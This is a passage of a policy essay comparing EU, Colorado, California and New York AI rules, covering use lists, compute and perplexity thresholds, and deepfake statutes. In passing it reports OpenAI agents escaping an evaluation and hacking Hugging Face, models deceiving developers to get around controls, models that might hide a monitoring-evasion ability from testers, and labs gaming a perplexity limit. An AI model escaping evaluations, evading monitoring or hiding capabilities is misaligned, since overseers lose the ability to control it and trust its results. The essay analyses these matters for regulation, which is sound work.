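If a provider advertises its chatbot for any task and never excludes hiring, the Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot then counts as high-risk, and the provider has all the resulting duties even if nearly all its customers use the chatbot only to write emails.

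The provider can avoid this by excluding hiring from the chatbot's intended uses. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product, because the draft calls for clear and consistent limits in everything the provider publishes. If the exclusion meets that standard, the chatbot isn't high-risk when it goes on sale. The retailer changes the intended purpose by using it to rank applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

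The duties then belong to a company that knows very little about the model. The original provider would normally have to supply documents and technical access, but Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exempts it if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same disclaimer also keeps the provider out of the high-risk rules. Another paragraph requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give. The retailer could rely on that, but the Act doesn't explain how the two provisions interact.

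*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem more generally. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and customers, who know the use, may not know about the failures. Microsoft, which sells general-purpose AI tools, funded the research, but the paper recommends bringing developers further into regulation, which doesn't obviously suit the company.

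The concept of intended purpose is even harder to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. A manager might tell an agent to cut a department's costs, and the agent might rank the employees for dismissal. Evaluating workers is a listed use, but neither the provider nor the manager planned it.

Lawyers at DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the user of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose, because the user chooses what to do with it. That fairly describes the retailer's position once the provider has excluded hiring as a use. As a general rule, it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention, or with the Commission's draft.

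The legislature responded by regulating the models separately. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The briefing describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The chapter has applied since August 2, 2025, and its duties don't depend on what a provider says its model is for. Most providers must document their models for the companies that build on them. Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for models above a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

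The added chapter lets the Commission deal with events that Annex III doesn't cover. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned about incidents like the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Annex III has no entry for hacking, and an attack that an agent starts by itself is not part of the agent's intended purpose.

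### How the lists can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require a new law. The Commission could plausibly add car insurance pricing, but it probably couldn't add a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm or a voice-cloning service popular with scammers, because neither fits any of the eight areas.

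The Commission has to review the list every year. Before adding a use, it must consider eleven criteria, such as how much harm the use has already caused and whether people can opt out. An addition can normally take effect only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, which either can extend to six. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the July 2026 amendments as the first to the Act, so the Commission had not used this power by then.

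Adding a ban to Article 5 requires a new law, and Parliament and the Council passed one for image-undressing systems after the Grok episode. They could move quickly because the Commission had already proposed a package of amendments in November 2025, a month before Grok's image-editing feature appeared. The package, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Parliament and the Council each added a ban during the negotiations, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

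The European Parliament adopted its position on March 26, 2026, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament and the Council had reached a provisional deal by May 8, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on June 29, and the presidents of both institutions signed the law on July 8, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law entered into force on July 27, and the ban has applied since December 2.

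It took a little over eleven months from the launch of Grok's feature for a ban to apply. It would probably have taken longer if a suitable bill had not already been under negotiation, since the AI Act itself took about three years from proposal to adoption. The amending law doesn't name Grok, but its preamble cites the "widespread use" of systems that generate nonconsensual intimate material.

### What the undressing ban covers

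The new ban covers AI systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A company violates the ban if it sells an app whose purpose is to make such material, or if its general image generator predictably produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A disclaimer wouldn't protect the maker of the general tool, because this second test depends on the system's design and capabilities rather than its intended purpose. The preamble mentions refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards and uses the state of the art as the standard for them. Even within the Act's list of banned practices, legislators added a test based on what a product can do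 in order to cover a general-purpose one.

The ban is broader than the American TAKE IT DOWN Act in that it covers sound and a provider can violate it before anyone publishes a picture. It also leaves more room for testing. The preamble accepts that developers may need to check whether a system produces child abuse material, where national law gives them a defence. American developers risk prosecution for such tests.

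But the European ban also depends on a list of body parts. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts, so the ban doesn't cover the ordinary bikini pictures that Grok made in great numbers. It could cover some of the skimpier ones, because the European list, unlike the American one, includes exposed buttocks.

Businesses that use a system to make the banned material also violate the ban. A teenager who uses one to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo for fun probably doesn't, because the ban doesn't cover personal use. The Act's disclosure duty for deepfakes doesn't cover it either. National criminal law may still apply to the teenager.

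### Delay in Europe and repeal in Colorado

The amending law that added the ban also postponed the duties for high-risk uses by a year or more. The table shows the status of the EU and Colorado rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | First planned start | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original Article 5 bans | February 2, 2025 | In effect |
| EU, chapter on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In effect |
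| EU, ban on undressing systems | December 2, 2026 | In effect |
| EU, duties for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| EU, duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Start on August 2, 2028 |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | February 2026 | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in effect |

The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Commission had wanted the power to start the duties early if enough standards or other guidance appeared, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

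The delay also widens a gap for older products. The high-risk duties won't apply to systems put on the market before the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the duties. Such systems have to comply by August 2, 2030 if they are meant for public authorities.

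Colorado's 2024 law defined high-risk systems as those that make "consequential decisions" or are a substantial factor in them. It required companies that build or use such systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in a system's output. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). xAI then challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 law will never take effect.

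The replacement, SB 26-189, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) lists the areas covered as employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The new law focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumers' rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The attorney general must issue rules on disclosure by January 1, 2027, when the law is due to start. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law.

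Colorado's old law defined high-risk systems by consequential decisions, which are also the focus of the new law. DLA Piper therefore overstates the change in scope when it contrasts the new law's focus with the old law's coverage of all high-risk systems. Colorado kept the basic idea of its list but cut the duties attached to it, while the EU kept its list but postponed the duties. This suggests that lawmakers and companies objected more to the cost of the duties than to the choice of uses.

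Colorado's approach may suit general-purpose tools somewhat better than the EU's, because it starts from the decision someone makes with the technology. A landlord who asks a chatbot to rank prospective tenants seems to be using covered technology if the ranking materially influences who gets the apartment, whatever the chatbot's maker intended.

### The case for listing uses

A list of uses can distinguish between settings where the same software is harmless and settings where it is dangerous. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely, for example in a crowd, but not those that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A rule covering all facial recognition would burden both kinds of system.

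Lists also help regulators, who don't have enough staff to inspect everything. Fry traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers worried that too many rules were holding industry back. They wanted officials to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other firms alone. Regulators enforcing a use list also don't have to measure how capable a model is.

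A company can check whether its product is on a list, at least if the product has one purpose. The EU has made this harder than necessary. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but the Commission didn't release a draft until May 19. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

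The high-risk lists also avoid some weaknesses of the deepfake statutes. The employment entry in Annex III applies all year, covers any kind of software, and requires no proof of intent to harm. A company can't avoid it by changing the medium or waiting a month, as a campaign can under Texas's election law. Its main options are to dispute the system's purpose or claim the Article 6(3) exemption.

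### What the lists may miss

Fry doubts that regulators can rank AI by risk. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry separates risk, where someone can estimate how likely and how bad an outcome is, from uncertainty, where nobody can, and argues that some AI technologies present uncertainty. This objection is weak against the entry on credit scoring, because credit scoring has a long history of measurable errors. It is much stronger against Article 7, which requires the Commission to show that a new use is at least as risky as the listed ones before adding it. That comparison is hardest for a new technology with no record of harm, which is where an early addition to the list would be most useful.

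Fry also argues that lawmakers' choice of which risks to list reflects whose interests they already take seriously and leaves out marginalised groups. The Act's rules on emotion recognition and lie detection offer some support for this. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Border authorities may use AI lie detectors on migrants where other law permits it, because Annex III lists these as high-risk and Article 5 doesn't ban them. Asylum seekers therefore get less protection than office workers, though lawmakers may have had security reasons for the difference.

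These arguments concern what a list could miss, and measurements are harder to find. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to generate realistic uses for facial recognition and classify each one under the EU Act. GPT-4 classified more than half of them as high-risk or prohibited, and compliance experts judged 94.5 percent of its classifications correct. AI developers who hadn't seen the classifications thought most of the uses were only slightly risky for society. Either the Act covers many fairly harmless uses of facial recognition or the developers underestimated the harm, and the study can't determine which.

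The study also does not count dangerous uses that the Act leaves out. Facial recognition is an easy test for the Act, because legislators argued about it at length while drafting. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with 46 areas of life, 40 of them taken from the Act and its amendments, so the model was more likely to suggest uses the drafters had already considered. To measure the gap, researchers would need people to rate the harm of many uses without reference to the Act, and then check how many of the most harmful ones it covers.

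## Capability thresholds for frontier models and their own gaps

Several American states have passed laws that, like the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, regulate the model rather than its use. Instead of a list like Annex III, such rules need a way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Every method that lawmakers and developers have tried so far has gaps.

### Compute thresholds in current law

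The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as posing "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that the Commission may change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

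California's SB 53 has no second route of this kind for models below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's drafters narrowed it to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation.

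New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same 10²⁶ threshold. The version the legislature passed that June also required a training cost above $100 million, and it covered some cheaper models derived from those above the threshold. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of this with definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on severity. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

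### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

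Leading developers now rarely publish both numbers, but Meta did for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38 percent of California's and New York's. Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold.

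A developer can do this calculation before training begins, so it knows early whether a law will apply. The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The developer must add the compute for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

### Thresholds set by testing

A safety framework starts from a danger rather than an amount of compute. The developer describes a threat, such as a person with basic scientific training making a biological weapon, and decides how much help from a model would make that threat serious. Testers then check whether the model can provide that much help. They may ask the model questions about laboratory problems, compare how novices perform with and without it, or have experts probe a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

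These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since a different prompt might have brought the ability out. Developers therefore sometimes act before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it hadn't confirmed this.

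Testing is a much closer measure of danger than compute, but it is expensive. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model would crush startups and waste effort on obviously harmless models. It recommends using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what restrictions to impose. SB 53 follows the first half of this advice by using compute to determine which models it covers. Large developers must then publish the capability thresholds they use, but the state doesn't set those thresholds or decide what happens when a model crosses one.

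A legislature that wanted to set capability thresholds would lack some of the methods it needed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework in June, concluded that its most important requirements relied on methods that didn't exist yet. The missing pieces included evaluations for severe risks, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors. Five months later, the Governor of California announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those recommendations would need the same methods.

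### When less compute produces a stronger model

Transformer argued for compute as a first filter on the grounds that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. This has since become less true. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

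Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed the line. Even so, the disclosure is awkward for the American laws, because SB 53 doesn't treat a model below 10²⁶ as a frontier model, however well it performs. The EU's lower threshold could still cover such a model.

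The trend may not last. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, partly because reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon account for much of the total. If so, a law that counts every stage of training would regain some accuracy, though it would still miss two ways that models gain ability.

One way to make a model more capable without increasing its training computation is to let it reason for longer when it answers. On many reasoning benchmarks, giving a model 100 times as much computation per question raises its score from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. The extra computation makes each question cost more than some misusers can afford, but probably not more than a government or a criminal group with a valuable target can.

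The other is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, a generous guess, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Alibaba had trained the underlying model on up to 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the total would still be well below the EU's threshold.

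New York's legislators anticipated this in their June 2025 bill, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would cover a large company's distillation, but DeepSeek's small training runs probably cost far less.

In 2024, Transformer suggested that legislators could count reinforcement learning, or even the compute a model uses when answering, toward the threshold. Alternatively, they could add a clause covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The EU's power to designate models amounts to this second option. It depends on the Commission noticing the model and being willing to act, so it is less predictable for developers than a numerical threshold.

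### The protein model outside the EU's definition

The Commission can use that power only on general-purpose models, so some dangerous specialised models may fall outside it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing vaccines and treatments, and possibly for designing pathogens that evade them.

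Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation. They call these judgments subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The legal argument depends only on the weaker premise that a model like this could become dangerous.

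The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 performs many tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether variety within one field is enough. ESM3 is less likely to qualify under the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins instead, and the guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the definition.

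Yet the Act's drafters evidently considered biology, since its criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. A specialised protein model can meet that criterion and still escape designation, because the Commission can apply the criteria only to general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission or a court could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly.

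Qureshi and colleagues also attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ training operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which is almost certainly a mistake. That version has 1.4 billion parameters, and one pass through its 771 billion tokens of data takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of that figure. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if its developer went through the data between two and three times. The gap is therefore wider than the paper suggests. Dropping the language test would bring the largest version within the guidelines' definition, but users can reach that version only through a service with safety filters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would remain below 10²³ operations unless its developer had repeated the data about fifteen times.

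President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold for such models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that developers had to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded the lower threshold, but the small one would not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

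### Which dangers count

Capability-based rules avoid listing uses, but most list dangers. Biden's order named three: a model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. The order introduced these with "such as", so officials could have added others.

California's SB 53 is stricter. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. New York's original bill set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100 people, and the amended Act largely adopts California's approach.

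The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide providers can follow to show they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The table compares them with California's list.

| Danger | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing one | Named |
| Cyberattack | Only if no human meaningfully oversees the model's conduct | Named, if large-scale and sophisticated |
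| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Named |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model | Only if no human meaningfully oversees the model's conduct | Not named |
| Manipulation of beliefs or behavior | Not named | Named, if aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Because of the condition about human oversight, the cyberattack entry in SB 53 doesn't cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a frontier model step by step. Such an attack could still do as much damage as one the model carried out alone.

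California's list does include one kind of fraud, "theft by false pretense", so an AI agent that ran an investment scam on its own could meet that part of the definition. But it would have to take more than $1 billion in one incident, which exceeds all the AI-related losses people reported to the FBI for 2025.

The first prominent test of SB 53 was a loss-of-control incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state decided the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. That is plausible because the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside evaluations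 designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

These elements work like those in an election deepfake statute, and an alarming event can fail to meet them for equally narrow reasons. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The governor's November recommendations include broader incident reporting and a power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Broader reporting would inform officials more than the public, since the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

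Other harms are further from what the lists cover. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) describes their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

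Even if every allegation is true, none of these harms involved a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The victims were also harmed in separate conversations, so they wouldn't count as 50 victims of a single incident. The EU's Code comes closer to covering these harms because signatories must look beyond the four named risks for others that could affect public health or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Commission could argue that this includes suicides linked to chatbots, though a provider could dispute whether the harm is systemic.

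SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so it would be unfair to call it underinclusive for this reason. Transformer made the same distinction in 2024, conceding that compute thresholds don't suit nonconsensual sexual imagery or racial bias, which need other rules. The states also didn't need a frontier law to sue, because consumer protection law commonly covers misrepresentations of a product's safety. But frontier laws mostly don't address the harms that the most powerful models most often do, and people could easily assume that they do.

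### A ban on traits that lead to superintelligence

Lawmakers can regulate what AI systems are able to do instead of relying on a short list of dangers, but the resulting law may cover too much. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would apply to systems people already use.

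Whether that makes the bill overinclusive depends on its purpose. If its sponsors want only to prevent machines far more capable than people, a ban that reaches ordinary chatbots covers a lot of conduct that doesn't cause the harm they are concerned about. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development, so its sponsors may well intend to cover some current systems. Reason's objection is strongest when applied to the criminal provisions, because a developer needs to know which traits are illegal before it trains a model that might have them.

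Traits also become less reliable as warning signs over time, because an ability that looks alarming when a rule is drafted may be standard a few years later. The autodialer test based on a phone's "capacity" had this problem. The performance test in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 had a milder form of it. The test compared models with one trained using 10²⁶ operations *in 2024*, and as methods improved, cheap and unremarkable models would eventually have met that standard.

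Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. California's November recommendations would let the state cap it. They describe it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". This definition would be weak if it became law, because a developer could have an employee approve each major step and argue that the design had human input, even if the employee understood little of the design.

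### A limit on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a limit would not need a list of dangers or traits. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

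Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure this earlier in November. He published figures on how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal. Labs would adopt common limits based on this measure and others, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

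The measure is called pretraining loss, or perplexity when expressed on a different scale. Testers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the loss gives the perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would be a minimum perplexity that labs agreed to stay above.

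A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold no longer covers the model, but the perplexity limit still does. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

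Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined capability score, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
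| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. This is good evidence against relying on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which also mentioned other measurements.

His second objection is that labs could game the limit. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks that changes to training could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, a developer could train a model to be less confident, so that the probability it gives the correct next word falls from 80 percent to 50 percent but the word still ranks first. The perplexity on that word would rise from 1.25 to 2, yet anyone who uses the model's top choice would get the same text. Labs would also have to agree on which text to test and how to divide it into tokens, because both affect the result.

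An outside tester could catch crude versions of this by checking whether a model performs much better than its perplexity would suggest. But this check relies on the capability tests that a perplexity limit was supposed to make less important. A compute threshold is harder to cheat, since a developer gains nothing from wasting compute and a large training run is difficult to hide.

Kaplan also worries that labs that reached the limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments. It says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, an admission a company has little reason to invent. Lorica mentions another side effect from the exchange, that labs could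 use the waiting period to find better training methods and then advance quickly when the limit rises.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these would fit a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for labs to wait before a much stronger new model helps build the next one. The additions answer the objection about reinforcement learning, and four measures would be harder for a lab to manipulate than one. But a model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability from its testers. The Institute for Security and Technology had also found in June that there were no accepted measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control yet.

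## Does the deepfake record support capability thresholds?

The history of deepfake law gives supporters of capability thresholds an argument with four premises:

1. Lists of uses miss harms that their drafters didn't name.
2. Frontier models have more unforeseen uses than deepfake tools.
3. Some of the missed harms would be too severe for a later amendment to repair.
4. Lawmakers can define and measure capabilities more completely than uses.

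The deepfake statutes directly support only one part of the argument for tying frontier-model rules to capability, the claim that lists of prohibited uses leave gaps. The rest of the argument needs other evidence, including from chemical weapons and drug law, where governments have tried to write definitions that nobody could escape by inventing a new substance.

### Why the lists left things out

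The lists omit some harms, most obviously fraud. But a legislature can omit a harm because nobody foresaw it, because a bill lacked the votes, or because another law already applied. Unforeseen harms are the best reason to regulate capability, since lawmakers can add a harm to the list once they know about it.

Few of the omissions in the deepfake statutes seem to result from lawmakers failing to foresee a misuse. Senators heard about a ransom call with an apparently cloned voice in June 2023, before most states had an election deepfake law. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday called the misuse of Grok "all too predictable". The record therefore shows that lists are incomplete, but it is much weaker evidence about whether lawmakers can anticipate what a new technology will do.

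Opponents of model regulation add that general law covers much of what the lists leave out. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares AI to a hammer. Attacking someone with a hammer is assault, and lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade, and to train prosecutors for cases that involve AI. The title of an IEEE Spectrum essay, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, states the same position.

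The fraud cases support Perault on whether existing law covers deepfakes, since wire fraud law applies to a cloned voice as fully as to a forged letter. They support him less on whether that law works in practice, because victims rarely find the caller. The comparison to a hammer manufacturer, who doesn't swing the hammer, also fails when the tool does the harmful work itself, as Grok did when it made and posted the pictures.

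Perault, whose firm invests in startups, also warns that rules on development would burden them. That is a fair objection to a rule that covers every developer, but it has less force against California's SB 53, whose revenue test exempts startups from most of its duties.

A toolmaker may yet be held liable under general law. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok, which is made by a SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes in order to gain market share. Virginia's complaint says that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Both suits rely on state consumer protection laws, as Chen (2026) reports in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*.

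The legal theory matters more here than the size of any penalty. Both states say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, but a developer could avoid that claim in future by making no promises about safeguards. Oregon also claims that releasing Grok without strong enough protections was itself a violation of its trade practices law, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). If a court accepts that claim, consumer law would impose something close to a safety duty on toolmakers without a new statute. No court has decided either case, and the states filed them eleven months after the image-editing feature appeared.

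### Most deepfake tools are small

The larger problem for the argument is that a threshold covering only frontier models would have missed most of the documented harm from deepfakes, because cloning a voice or forging a photograph doesn't take a frontier model.

Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a smartphone. The model has 886 million parameters but uses only about 100 million of them at each step. Its developer, Zyphra, trained it on 4.5 trillion positions, which are units of text and audio. The usual formula gives a rough estimate of the main model's training compute:

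6 × (1 × 10⁸) × (4.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹

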